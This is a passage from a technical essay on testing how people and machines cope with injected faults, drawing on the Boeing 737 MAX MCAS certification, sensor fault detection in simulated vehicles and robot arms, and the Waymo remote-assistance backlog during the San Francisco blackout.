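| Starting point | A direct command to the stabilizer | A false high reading from the left sensor |
| Spinning trim wheel, heavy column, dropping nose | Yes | Yes |
| Shaking column | No | Yes |
| Airspeed and altitude alerts | No | Yes |
| Repeated activation | No | Yes |

MCAS also changed after the first tests. Initially, it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees. JATR (2019), an international review of the certification, described this as a change from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive one. Boeing reassessed the hazard and kept the same rating.

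KNKT contradicts itself on whether pilots ever tried the larger movement. According to one passage, which describes Boeing's own assessment, pilots evaluated the full low-speed movement in the simulator and rated it minor. According to a later passage, the simulations covered only the 0.6-degree limit at high speed. Boeing regarded high speed as the worse case, and the limit had hardly changed there.

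How fast a pilot reacts matters much more with a limit of 2.5 degrees than with one of 0.6. MCAS moves the stabilizer 0.27 degrees a second, so it reaches the lower limit and stops after 2.2 seconds, even if the pilot does nothing, but takes about 9.3 seconds to reach the higher one. With the higher limit, a pilot who reacts after eight seconds has let the stabilizer move 2.16 degrees, compared with 0.81 for one who reacts after three.

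Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activation but judged it no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would fully reverse each movement before the next. If a pilot instead reversed only 1.5 of every 2.5 degrees (illustrative numbers), the stabilizer would be 4 degrees out of position after four rounds, further than any single activation could move it.

### Boeing's reasoning and the NTSB's reply

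Boeing based its case on guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. A manufacturer rates each possible failure by severity, and the rating determines how much further analysis it must do. To rate a failure that pilots are supposed to correct, it has to assume how they will respond. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily notice the movement and could override it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately relieve the force on the column and follow the emergency steps they had memorised. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its aircraft. The FAA's flight test guide contained the assumption about relieving the force almost word for word, and Boeing also followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds.

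There is a reasonable argument for testing only the stabilizer's movement. A stabilizer can run away for many reasons, such as a stuck switch or a wiring fault, and pilots have one memorised procedure for all of them. If they can recover from the movement, a single test seems to cover every cause. In Boeing's simulator, pilots could recover by pulling on the column, without touching the switches that disconnect the motor, even after MCAS had moved the stabilizer to its limit and beyond.

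On this basis Boeing rated the failure "major", two levels below "catastrophic". With that rating, Boeing didn't have to draw a fault tree (a diagram that traces a dangerous event back to its possible causes) or systematically study what happens when each part fails. KNKT argues that such a study could have revealed that MCAS depended on a single sensor. The assumption about pilots was therefore part of the reason Boeing didn't have to do the analysis that might have led it to test the sensor fault.

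The level between the two, "hazardous", applies when the workload is so high that the crew can't be relied on to perform its tasks accurately or completely. To choose between "major" and "hazardous", Boeing needed to know how well pilots cope under the full workload, but its simulator tests left out much of it.

The NTSB accepted that Boeing's assumptions were consistent with the guidance, so it criticised the guidance too. It pointed out that the FAA let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond correctly, partly on condition that they had designed the warnings to minimise crew errors. The regulations also required alerts to be understandable when several occurred together, and safety analyses to consider what warnings the crew would receive. Boeing had not examined how the combined alarms would affect the pilots' choice of procedure. In an NTSB press release, the board's chairman,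 Robert Sumwalt, said the crews in the two accidents "did not react" as expected. The release added that the board had not analysed the pilots' own actions.

Boeing may have had an earlier warning. Broderick reports in *Early Simulator Trials Foreshadowed Boeing 737 MAX Pilot Issues* that something similar happened when Boeing's own test pilots used the simulator six years before the Lion Air crash.

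### What the pilots did in three seconds

The reaction times in KNKT's report show how easily a pass condition can be too vague. When MCAS first activated on Flight 610, the captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, which met the three-second standard. But pulling on the column did not stop MCAS, which kept moving the stabilizer for ten seconds before he pressed the trim switches. At the second activation he took eight seconds to press them. KNKT finds the delay understandable, since he was reacting to the force on the column and had already countered it by pulling. He would still fail a test that timed his use of the switches, though he would pass one that timed only "the pilot's response".

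A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before and landed safely. This is the best evidence for Boeing's view that pilots could handle the failure, but that crew had help from a third pilot travelling in the cockpit, who told the captain that the aircraft was diving. The captain declared an urgent problem to air traffic control at 14:25:46 UTC. The flight recorder shows the automatic movement stopping 2 minutes and 22 seconds later, at 14:28:08, when he disconnected the motor. He then reconnected it to see what would happen, and the movement returned almost at once.

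This crew had found a correction that worked, but the next crew never learned of it. The captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts, but not about the shaking column or the use of the disconnect switches. He also filed a safety report outside office hours, and the airline's safety department acknowledged it at about 8:30 the next morning, after Flight 610 had crashed. The correction log described earlier would have included the switch position and its effect.

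### Inject the cause, and inject it far enough back

In dependability research terms, the faulty sensor was the fault, the false angle in the computers was the error, and the unwanted nose-down movement was the failure. Boeing injected the failure directly, which is quicker and works when the failure looks the same whatever caused it, as with the servers Netflix switches off. But a false angle of attack has other effects that the pilots also see, and those change what they think is wrong. A drill should therefore inject the cause as well as the effect whenever a person has to diagnose the problem.

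Suppose a knock leaves the forklift's laser scanner pointing five degrees to one side. Engineers who inject only an effect of this fault would command the forklift to brake and watch whether the supervisor releases it safely. The supervisor would see one stopped forklift and one message. If the engineers rotate the scanner's data instead, an object 10 metres away appears about 0.9 metres from its true position, while the camera still shows it in the right place. Within a few seconds, the forklift might brake for a wall that isn't in its path, lose track of its own position and set off a collision alarm. Even if software detects the disagreement between the sensors, the supervisor still has to work out that these problems have one cause and decide which sensor to trust.

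The engineers also need to alter the data where it leaves the scanner, before any program receives it. If they alter only the data that the braking program reads, the program that calculates the forklift's position still gets correct data and raises no alarm.

No team can inject every cause of failure. The NTSB asked manufacturers to consider all possible alerts and indications, which is a lot of work for a complicated machine. Teams can reduce this work by grouping causes according to what the operator would see and hear, then testing at least one from each group. If a loose cable and a software crash produce the same two messages, one of them may be enough for testing the operator, though engineers may still want to test the machine with both.

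Testing the effect alone is still a useful first step. It shows whether a person can physically recover once they know what to do, which is roughly what Boeing's tests established. Adding the alarms might not have changed Boeing's rating, because test pilots who expect a fault may cope with several alarms better than an airline crew just after take-off or a supervisor who is already dealing with another forklift.

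### Changes to the aircraft and the guidance

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual. It described the signs of a false angle-of-attack reading and instructed pilots to disconnect the stabilizer motor and leave it disconnected. The Ethiopian crash four months later suggests that better instructions were not enough.

Boeing then redesigned MCAS. The revised software compares the two sensors and does not activate when they disagree by too much. It activates only once each time the angle rises too high. This time Boeing had to submit fault trees for MCAS. The advisory board that reviewed the redesign accepted its combined safety assessment of August 2020, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

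Changes to the warnings took longer. The Seattle Times' *FAA tells Boeing it doubts MAX 10 will meet safety standard deadline* reported in 2022 that the 737 was the only Boeing jet whose alerting system failed the modern standard, which requires the system to help pilots tell alerts apart and prioritise them. European regulators had also insisted on an additional angle-of-attack sensor for the MAX 10, the largest model. The FAA required updates to both the flight-control software and the crew alerts before it approved the MAX 7, the smallest model, in August 2026 (FAA, 2026).

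The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, with an enhanced angle-of-attack system. Boeing describes it as the first commercial aircraft certified fully under a 2020 US law that requires more complete documentation of safety assessments and human factors evaluations. Any newly certificated 737 must have the enhanced protections from October 2027, and existing MAX aircraft must have them by October 2029, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. The required changes include a way for pilots to silence stall and overspeed warnings. The Lion Air captain could have used such a control to stop the shaking of his control column, which lasted throughout his flight. Boeing had delivered nearly 2,500 MAX aircraft by the end of September 2026, so many passengers will fly on aircraft without these changes for up to three more years.

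The NTSB also asked the FAA to develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots and to include those methods in its regulations and guidance. Manufacturers have since produced their own guidance. A working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association reviewed the recommendations that followed the crashes, and GAMA (2023) lists pilot assumptions, response times and the choice of representative pilots among its main topics. In December 2024 the group added a method for predicting crew errors, listed on GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* page, and in December 2025 it added a guide to choosing pilots for such tests. These are industry guides rather than FAA rules, so they don't by themselves fulfil the NTSB's request.

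## Injecting sensor faults into simulated robots and vehicles

Boeing's tests did not inject a false sensor reading. In a simulator, engineers can do this thousands of times without endangering anyone. Recent experiments with faults injected into simulated cars and robot arms suggest that a second sensor helps much less with some faults than with others, and that a robot can break a safety rule and still finish its task. It is less certain that the simulated faults resemble real ones. When one team repeated some of its simulated failures on a real car, an average of 60% to 92% recurred, depending on the fault.

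### Two sensors, three sensors

Suppose the forklift's camera puts a pallet 10 metres away and its laser scanner, or lidar, puts it at 13. At least one is wrong, but the forklift can't tell which from the two readings alone. The cautious response is to rely on neither sensor and stop. The redesigned MCAS also stops relying on its two sensors when they disagree.

A third sensor makes a vote possible. If a radar measures 10.2 metres and the other two sensors measure 10 and 13, the software can use the median (the middle value), 10.2. The faulty reading would pull the average up to about 11.1. But the vote fails when two sensors share a fault. If two lidars on the same bent bracket both measure 13 metres and the camera measures 10, the median is 13 and the software ignores the only correct reading.

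With more sensors, engineers can compare groups. *Efficient Sensor Fault Detection Using Group Testing* (2015) describes a method that splits a group of sensors in two, estimates the machine's state separately from each half and checks whether the estimates agree. A mismatch means the group contains a faulty sensor, and tests on other groups narrow down which one it is.

### Comparing a reading with its prediction

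Software can also check a single sensor against a prediction. The usual tool is a Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the next reading from earlier data, then moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading that arrives. The test turns the difference into a score:

q = (z − p)² / S

Here z is the reading, p is the prediction and S is the expected variance of their difference, which includes both sensor noise and prediction uncertainty. If the forklift predicts a distance of 10 metres, the lidar measures 13 and the variance is 1 square metre, the score is 9. In a healthy system 95% of scores fall below 3.84, so a score of 9 raises an alarm. *Real-Time Sensor Anomaly Detection and Recovery in Connected Automated Vehicle Sensors* (2019) adds that this test works only if the prediction errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero.

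A 95% threshold is too strict for most machines. At ten readings a second, a healthy sensor would cause a false alarm every two seconds on average. Raising the threshold to 10.83, the 99.9% level, cuts this to one every 100 seconds, but the check would then accept the 13-metre reading.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, recommends taking a moving average of each sensor's scores to expose slow degradation. Suppose dirt on the lidar doubles the variance of the differences. Only about 17% of single scores would exceed 3.84, compared with 5% before, but the average of 50 scores would rise to about 2 from its normal range of about 0.6 to 1.4. *Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (2025) uses single scores to find spikes and moving averages to find persistent faults.

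Averaging has also worked on a real failure. *Physics-informed machine learning for sensor fault detection with flight test data* (2020) applies a similar method to recordings from an aircraft on which a sensor broke shortly before the 2,500-second mark. The averaged error was negligible until the break and then grew. However, the broken sensor gave erratic readings, which are easier to detect than plausible but wrong ones.

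### Why slow drift gets through

The weakness of the prediction test is that the filter predicts from the same readings it has to check. Suppose the forklift is parked 10 metres from a wall, the lidar takes ten readings a second, and the filter moves its estimate 20% of the way towards each one. For simplicity, this example ignores random noise, holds the variance at 1 and assumes no other sensor corrects the estimate.

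If the lidar suddenly starts to read 3 metres too far, the first score is 9. The estimate then moves to 10.6 metres, so the next difference is 2.4 metres and the score is 5.76. The third score is 3.69, which is below the threshold. The alarm therefore stops after two readings, although the lidar still reads 3 metres too far. *On the optimality of Kalman Filter for Fault Detection* (2023) reports the same pattern after a sudden fault, a large peak followed by a sharp fall.

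If the filter rejects every lidar reading that fails the test, it avoids following the faulty sensor, but its uncertainty grows because it has to predict without lidar. Once the variance reaches 2.4, the same 3-metre difference scores 3.75 and passes.

Slow drift may never raise an alarm. If the lidar's error grows by 10 centimetres a second, it increases by 1 centimetre with each reading. The gap between reading and prediction settles at 0.01 / 0.2 = 0.05 metres, which gives a score of 0.0025. After 30 seconds the lidar is wrong by 3 metres, the same error that scored 9 when it appeared all at once. In this example, the error would have to grow by about 3.9 metres a second to trigger the alarm.

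*AMZ Driverless* (2019) reports that a driverless racing car's test for faulty sensor readings worked flawlessly for isolated bad readings but detected drift only after a long time, when the error was already large. The team added a separate drift check, which needs more than two sensors measuring the same quantity to work well.

Comparing the lidar with an independent measurement also helps. If the camera still measures 10 metres and the difference between the two sensors has a variance of 1, their disagreement passes the 95% threshold after about 20 seconds. A warehouse could fix a marker at a known distance from the charging point and have each forklift measure that distance whenever it charges.

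### Six kinds of sensor fault

The table shows the same filter applied to six common faults. Where the forklift is moving, it approaches a wall at 1.5 metres a second and the filter is given its speed.

| Fault | What the prediction test does | A better check |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout: no readings arrive | Nothing, because there is no reading to score | A timer that starts after each reading |
| Frozen value: the last reading repeats | Misses it; the score settles at about 0.56, or at zero if the forklift is parked | An alarm for identical values, since real readings vary slightly |
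| Offset: every reading is wrong by the same amount | Catches a large one at the start, then may go quiet | A second sensor or a known marker |
| Slow drift: the error grows gradually | Usually misses it | A second sensor or a known marker, checked regularly |
| Delay: readings arrive half a second late | Misses it at this speed, because the error is only 0.75 metres | The time of measurement, sent with each reading |
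| Contradictory content: the camera shows an empty aisle, the lidar an obstacle | Misses it if each sensor agrees with its own earlier readings | A direct comparison of what the sensors detect |

Engineers can reproduce many of these faults with the toolkit from *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026). It has 94 routines for adding faults to recorded data: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. The faults are sorted by cause into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. Each frame is labelled with the injected fault and its severity, so engineers can check a detector's output. The team calls gradual drift particularly insidious because the vehicle keeps operating while its sensors fall out of agreement. For faults that develop gradually, such as an ageing laser, the toolkit can raise the severity in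 steps from mild to extreme.

When software detects a possible fault in a sensor, it can give that sensor less weight, or estimate the sensor's error and subtract it. In an example in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, rain makes a camera occasionally fail the prediction test while the radar works normally, so the filter can rely more on the radar. Either response keeps the machine running but can hide the fault from the supervisor. Possenti and colleagues point out that combining sensors in this way can mask a fault without identifying the faulty sensor. A drill should therefore require an alert and a log entry whenever the software reduces a sensor's weight or corrects its readings.

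The alert should also identify the faulty sensor. For tests with injected faults, Pittorino and Roveri propose measuring how long detection takes and how often the system identifies the right source. They warn that finding the cause is hard because several faults can occur together and one fault can disturb other parts of the system. For example, if a forklift corrects its position using a drifting lidar, the system may flag the wheel sensors instead.

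### Camera and lidar faults in a driving system

Two earlier tools injected faults into driving software as a whole. AVFI corrupted sensor inputs, neural networks and other components of cars in the CARLA driving simulator. DriveFI searched industry-grade driving software for the faults that harmed safety most.

In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Tian, Ding and colleagues injected camera and lidar faults into Apollo, driving software from Baidu, the company behind the Wuhan robotaxis. Apollo combines data from the two sensors to locate and classify objects. The team modelled 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults, tested each in 100 simulated traffic scenarios, and repeated the whole experiment ten times.

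The team first ran each scenario without a fault and kept it only if the car drove safely. A search program then tried different settings for the fault, such as the angle of a tilted lidar. It kept the settings that brought the car closest to a collision or furthest from its normal path, then combined and altered them to produce new ones. Violations included collisions, blocking other road users, speeding, running a red light and failing to reach the destination.

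Every lidar fault caused more violations than the worst camera fault. A broken camera lens caused 34.2 violations on average, while the mildest lidar fault, noise from a faulty circuit, caused 51. The gap was widest for misalignment, where tilting the camera caused 0.6 violations and tilting the lidar caused 95. The team attributes the difference between the sensors to Apollo's design, which takes the positions of obstacles from the lidar and uses the camera mainly to classify them. When the lidar puts an obstacle in the wrong place, a correct camera image does little to fix the error.

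The reverse also happened with traffic lights, whose colour lidar can't measure well. When a fault tinted the camera image yellow, Apollo mistook a yellow light for green and drove through, and a red tint made it stop at a green light. Strong light was worse than the problems in either sensor alone might suggest, because it degraded the camera and the lidar together, leaving Apollo with no good source of data.

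These numbers don't show how often faults cause accidents on the road, because the search program was looking for dangerous settings. They also depend on the range of settings it could choose from, as the team acknowledges, so a smaller lidar tilt might have caused far fewer violations. Rain on both sensors caused 38.7 violations, fewer than half the 85.8 caused by rain and snow on the lidar alone, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. Perhaps the lidar fault caused more because it also covered snow and mud.

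The team also suggests that Apollo can adjust to an ageing lidar because the sensor deteriorates gradually. Weak or missing laser beams caused fewer violations (60.8) than most other lidar faults, but a single traffic scenario is too short to show gradual adjustment. The racing car's trouble with drift is another reason to doubt the suggestion.

### EAST: faults in simulated robot arms

*EAST* (Embodied AI Safety Testing), by Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), extended fault injection to embodied AI, which controls a physical body such as a robot. It runs tests in digital twins, which are detailed simulations of physical systems. Only one of its eight faults affects a sensor, by masking the target object in the camera image. The others alter the written instruction, the objects, the gripper or the timing of the arms.

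To choose the faults, the team collected 107 reports of hazards and failures from 15 papers. It kept the 81 that described a harmful result or an unsafe condition that software could check, sorted them into seven categories, and matched each category with faults that could produce it. A program then generates the test cases and checks that the fault can apply to the task, the settings are physically possible, the task still makes sense, and the hazard can occur. It removes duplicates and finalizes the list and its order before any test runs.

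The team tested two trained models that control robot arms, ACT and RDT. ACT uses camera images and joint positions, while RDT also follows written instructions. Both performed six tasks, including passing a block from one arm to the other, opening a microwave and placing a container on a plate. Because some faults apply only to RDT or only to the handover task, there were 74 possible combinations of task, model and fault.

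For each run, EAST first confirms from the simulator's records that the fault took effect. It then checks whether the robot encountered the hazard and whether it broke a safety rule, such as keeping a minimum distance or releasing an object in the right place. It records separately whether the robot completed its task. The table shows the results of 200 runs per fault.

| Injected fault | Runs in which the robot met the hazard | Runs with a safety violation |
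|---|---|---|
| Target masked in the camera image | 150 | 85 |
| Target removed from the instruction | 166 | 67 |
| Roles swapped in the instruction | 166 | 67 |
| Object moved or turned | 116 | 68 |
| Friction changed | 166 | 68 |
| Gripper command changed | 103 | 76 |
| One arm delayed | 163 | 68 |
| Block released at the wrong time in a handover | 200 | 200 |

The camera fault took effect in all 200 runs, but in 50 of them the robot failed its task without reaching the hazard. The violation rate is 42.5% of all runs, or about 57% of those in which the robot reached the hazard. A forklift team should report both figures and record runs that never reach the hazard as "no result".

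The counts in the right-hand column are similar even for very different faults. Changing the friction of an object caused 68 violations, and removing a word from an instruction caused 67. Some violations may therefore come from tasks that the models do badly even without a fault. The team's control runs are evidence against this, because 1,600 runs in which the injected change had no effect produced no reported safety failures. But EAST counts a safety failure only if the robot met the hazard under test, so it is unclear whether a control run in which the robot simply dropped something would have counted. Tian, Ding and colleagues dealt with this problem more directly by discarding every scenario in which the car drove unsafely without a fault.

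In a separate comparison with 600 tests per method, EAST was no better at finding violations than a random choice of valid tests. Violations occurred in 35.3% of EAST's valid tests and 36.1% of the random ones, and the random tests produced more distinct patterns of failure (39 compared with 27). EAST covered more combinations, however. In each of five rounds, it tried all 74 and obtained valid results for 63, whereas random choice tried 59 to 63 and obtained valid results for 53 to 59. For a team that can run only a few dozen drills, a systematic list prevents gaps, and adding some random tests may find failures that nobody thought to list.

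In the same comparison, the robots completed their task in 281 runs despite a safety violation. In one case, the team reversed an instruction so that it told the robot to put the plate on the container. The robot released the container too far from the centre of the plate, which counted as a violation, but later completed the original task. That violation was minor, but a forklift could pass dangerously close to somebody and still deliver its pallet on time, so a drill has to check the whole journey as well as the delivery.

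### Do simulated faults resemble real ones?

The main objection to all these experiments is that a fault injected through software may not behave like a real one. Yu and colleagues found discrepancies between the faults that existing tools simulate and the failures that occur in practice, though their survey covers AI systems in general. Possenti and colleagues used physical formulas where they could, for example to calculate how rain weakens a radar signal, but chose many of their severity levels by rule of thumb. They simulated water inside a sensor only by reproducing its effect on the output. Tian, Li and colleagues left tests on real robots to future work.

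To compare simulation with hardware, Tian, Ding and colleagues put Apollo on a real car and recreated five fault conditions. In each of five rounds, they picked ten simulated violations per fault and tried to reproduce them on the car.

| Fault | How the team recreated it | Violations that recurred: average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked camera lens | Sheets of paper over part of the lens | 60% (50–70%) |
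| Dirty camera lens | Coloured confetti on the lens | 62% (50–70%) |
| Tilted lidar | Turned by hand | 82% (70–90%) |
| Displaced lidar | Mounted in a different position | 80% (70–90%) |
| Strong light on both sensors | A powerful flashlight | 92% (80–100%) |

About three-quarters of the violations recurred, averaged over the five faults. This is good evidence that the weaknesses found in simulation are real, especially in the lidar cases. The team's stronger claim, that the effects are reliable and deterministic, is hard to reconcile with the camera results, where about two in five violations did not recur. The team also published no comparable rates for the same car with clean sensors, so some of the failures might have had another cause.

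The comparison leaves two larger gaps. The first is that confetti only imitates dirt. The experiment tested whether a real car reacts to confetti as the simulated car reacted to simulated dirt, but not whether confetti or simulated dirt resembles mud from a wet road. Recordings from sensors that failed in service would help, as with the broken aircraft sensor. A warehouse could record data from a damaged lidar before sending the lidar for repair, then replay the data in its simulator.

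The other gap is that the team chose only cases that had already failed in simulation. The results show how often the simulator raised a false alarm, but not how often it missed a danger. To measure that, engineers would also have to repeat on hardware some of the cases that passed in simulation. The team was selective to protect people and equipment, and it used cardboard boxes as road users for the same reason.

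Suppose a team simulates 1,000 sensor faults on a forklift, which passes 800 of the tests. The team picks 30 of those passes at random and repeats them with a real forklift in a closed aisle. Even if all 30 pass again, the team can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate among the 800 is below about 10%, which could mean nearly 80 missed failures. Ruling out a rate above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 repeats without a failure, or somewhat fewer because there are only 800 passes to sample from. A team that can't run that many should use its hardware tests on the faults that could injure someone, and should not describe the remaining simulated passes as confirmed.

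## Too few operators: Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

The experiments with simulated cars and robot arms put faults into one machine at a time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco gave a whole fleet of robotaxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, the same problem at once. Their software had a rule for crossing junctions where the traffic lights were dead, but it sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm the decision. Remote assistants are people who advise the cars but do not steer or brake them. The requests arrived faster than the assistants could answer them, so cars stood waiting in the road.

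### From a substation fire to a backlog

The blackout began with a fire at a substation run by PG&E, the local utility. It cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of PG&E's customers in the city (Fortune, 2025). KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) places the blackout in the evening, but a report on Lightsource says it started at 2:30 pm and the first complaint about a stalled Waymo came moments later. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, also told a hearing in March that problems with driverless cars began almost immediately (The Voice of San Francisco).

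Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout, explains how the backlog formed. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the software occasionally sends a person a request to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and says they worked well in smaller outages. This time, so many signals were dark that requests spiked and answers were delayed. The waiting cars added to the congestion on streets where police were already directing traffic.

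Waymo paused its service that evening and told the cars to pull over and park so it could return them to its depots in waves. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Mayor Daniel Lurie said that after hearing some cars were blocking emergency vehicles, he phoned the company's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

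Before Waymo published its account, outside experts suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith considered three explanations: the connection had failed, the cars had rejected the assistants' advice, or Waymo had no good way to manage more requests than its assistants could handle. Waymo's account fits the third. But Axios reported that the blackout also knocked out mobile networks, so poor connections may have made the delays worse.

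### Counting stops and cars

The county transportation authority (SFCTA) says in its summary of the March hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That is hard to believe, because Axios put Waymo's fleet in the city at about 1,000 cars. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Frances Wang, ABC7, 2026) gives a more plausible account, in which city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. A car that stopped at three junctions would count three times, so the figure doesn't show how many cars stalled.

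If all 1,000 cars were on the road, they stopped 1.6 times each on average. The number of cars that stopped could be much lower than 1,000 if some stopped repeatedly. In January, Waymo had still given neither the number of stalled cars nor a timeline, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At the hearing, it declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. The length of the stops matters at least as much as their number. 1,600 stops would add up to about 53 hours of blocked road if they averaged two minutes each, and about 267 hours if they averaged ten.

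Waymo also says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which is good evidence that the driving software could usually cope with a dark junction. However, the 7,000 may include cars that crossed after waiting ten minutes for an answer. There was roughly one long stop for every four or five crossings, although some of those stops may have been elsewhere, such as behind another stationary Waymo.

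People had to retrieve at least 63 cars, according to SFCTA, and first responders removed at least two of them. A Waymo spokesman told KQED that the company's staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved a car in two cases. By either count, most of the stops ended without anyone going to the car.

### The ambulance and the phone line

At least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services. SFCTA reports that an ambulance lost 40 minutes and that cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Patrick Rabbitt, the fire department's deputy chief of operations, said firefighters can ask Waymo to move a stalled car remotely, but can't always get through by phone. Sometimes the remote operator can't move the car, and firefighters have to do it themselves.

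The city's emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, Carroll says in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. One member of her staff was on hold for 53 minutes. The hotline was supposed to help when something went wrong with the cars, but Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline.

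This delay could have been especially harmful because dispatchers had information that Waymo's assistants needed. A car in a queue may detect only the vehicles around it, while the dispatcher knows that an ambulance is stuck further back. If the dispatcher is on hold, an assistant may spend the next half-minute helping a car on an empty street instead of one in that queue.

### Working out the queue

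Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that as of February, about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The 70 include a US team that deals with emergency responders and the aftermath of collisions. KQED writes that Waymo employs 70 assistants, but it must employ more to keep 70 on duty around the clock.

Waymo has not said how many requests arrived during the blackout or how many it usually receives. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their cars need help. The figures below are therefore assumptions, except for the number of assistants (70), which is for February.

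Suppose each answer takes 30 seconds. An assistant clears two requests a minute, so 70 assistants clear 140. If 200 requests arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute. In symbols:

B = (a − c) × t

w = B / c

Here a is the number of requests that arrive each minute, c is the number the assistants can answer each minute, t is the number of minutes since the surge began, B is the backlog and w is the wait for a new request. After ten minutes, the backlog is 600 and a new request waits 600 / 140 = 4.3 minutes. Less than five minutes into the surge, the wait passes two minutes, the length of stop that Waymo counted in its data.

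These formulas assume that requests keep arriving at the same rate. In practice, a car that is already waiting probably won't send another request, so the rate falls as more cars join the queue. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive for an average of five minutes before they need help again. At first they send 200 requests a minute, as before. Once every assistant is busy, the wait settles at:

w = N / c − d

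N is the number of cars, d is the driving time between requests, and w now includes the time taken to answer. At 140 answers a minute, the wait levels off at about 2.1 minutes instead of growing past four.

| Assistants free to help | Time per answer | Answers a minute | Wait once it has settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 seconds | 140 | 2.1 minutes |
| 70 | 60 seconds | 70 | 9.3 minutes |
| 35 | 60 seconds | 35 | 23.6 minutes |

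Doubling the time per answer more than quadruples the wait. An assistant could easily need twice as long at a dark junction where a police officer is waving cars through. A company that bases its staffing on an ordinary day's answer times may therefore have far too few people in a blackout. The scenario in the bottom row is also possible, because the assistants on duty serve several cities.

The second formula still underestimates delays from traffic. Smith points out that some of the stalled Waymos were blocking others. Even after an assistant tells a blocked car to proceed, it can't move until the car in front does. If the assistants answer the rear car first, they spend 30 seconds without clearing any road, and the car may have to request help again. Smith suspects that poor handling of the queue can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone.

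### What a load drill would vary

In a drill with one car, 70 assistants are available for a single request. One answers it in 30 seconds, the car drives on, and the company records a pass. A drill with 100 cars, each needing help every five minutes, would also pass, because 20 requests a minute use only a seventh of the assistants' capacity. On the assumed figures, a lasting backlog appears only above 140 requests a minute, so neither drill would reveal it.

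Engineers can create that load without putting 1,000 cars on the road. They can record real requests, including the camera images, and replay them on the assistants' screens at a chosen rate. The assistants answer as usual, but their answers go to a simulator. Engineers can use a few real cars on a closed track to test what a vehicle does while it waits for an answer.

| What to vary | Example | What it can reveal |
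|---|---|---|
| Number of requests | 50, 100, 150 and 200 a minute | The point at which waits start to grow |
| Timing | 500 requests spread over ten minutes, then all within one | Whether a short burst causes long waits even when the average load is low |
| Difficulty | Empty junctions, then junctions with police directing traffic | How much longer an answer takes in a real emergency |
| Staff | A full shift, then one with a whole control centre offline | Whether the remaining assistants can cope |
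| Order of answers | First come, first served, then urgent cases first | How long a car that blocks an ambulance has to wait |
| Phone calls | 31 calls from dispatchers during the surge | Whether the hotline and the cars compete for the same people |
| Recovery | A drop to 50 requests a minute after ten minutes at 200 | How long the backlog outlasts the surge |

In the last case, the assistants clear 90 more requests a minute than arrive, so a backlog of 600 takes nearly seven minutes to disappear.

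The order in which assistants answer requests can matter more than the number of assistants. Suppose 10 of the 200 requests each minute come from cars that are blocking an emergency vehicle. If the assistants answer these first, nearly all of these cars get a response within about half a minute, even though the total backlog keeps growing. After ten minutes, the other cars wait about 4.6 minutes instead of 4.3. This works only if the assistants know which requests are urgent, so the drill should include a dispatcher who has that information and must pass it on by phone.

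The pass condition should limit the longest waits, since an average can look good even if one car blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes. It should also cover the car's behaviour. Smith argues that a car that keeps moving safely, or reaches a minimal risk condition, counts as "level 4", an industry category for vehicles that can handle problems themselves within set conditions. If the car merely pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't, he thinks level 3 is arguably more accurate. A drill could require a car to leave the junction after waiting 30 seconds and continue waiting at the kerb.

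The same problem can arise with far fewer machines. Suppose the lights fail in a warehouse with 30 forklifts and all of them send help requests to one supervisor. If each answer takes 30 seconds, the last forklift waits 15 minutes. Only four get an answer within two minutes, although each would have met that limit if tested alone.

### Mock disasters and backup operators

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, said Waymo should hold mock disaster drills at its testing facilities and invite city officials. He called the blackout a preview of what would happen in an earthquake. Including officials would be useful because they could test the hotline as real callers. But a handful of cars on a test site would not overload the assistants, so the drill would also need replayed requests.

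Missy Cummings, who directs the autonomy and robotics centre at George Mason University, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and ensure that companies have backup operators for a catastrophic failure. She and Koopman also favour extra permit requirements once a fleet exceeds a certain size, according to the Reuters report of her remarks in Cyprus Mail.

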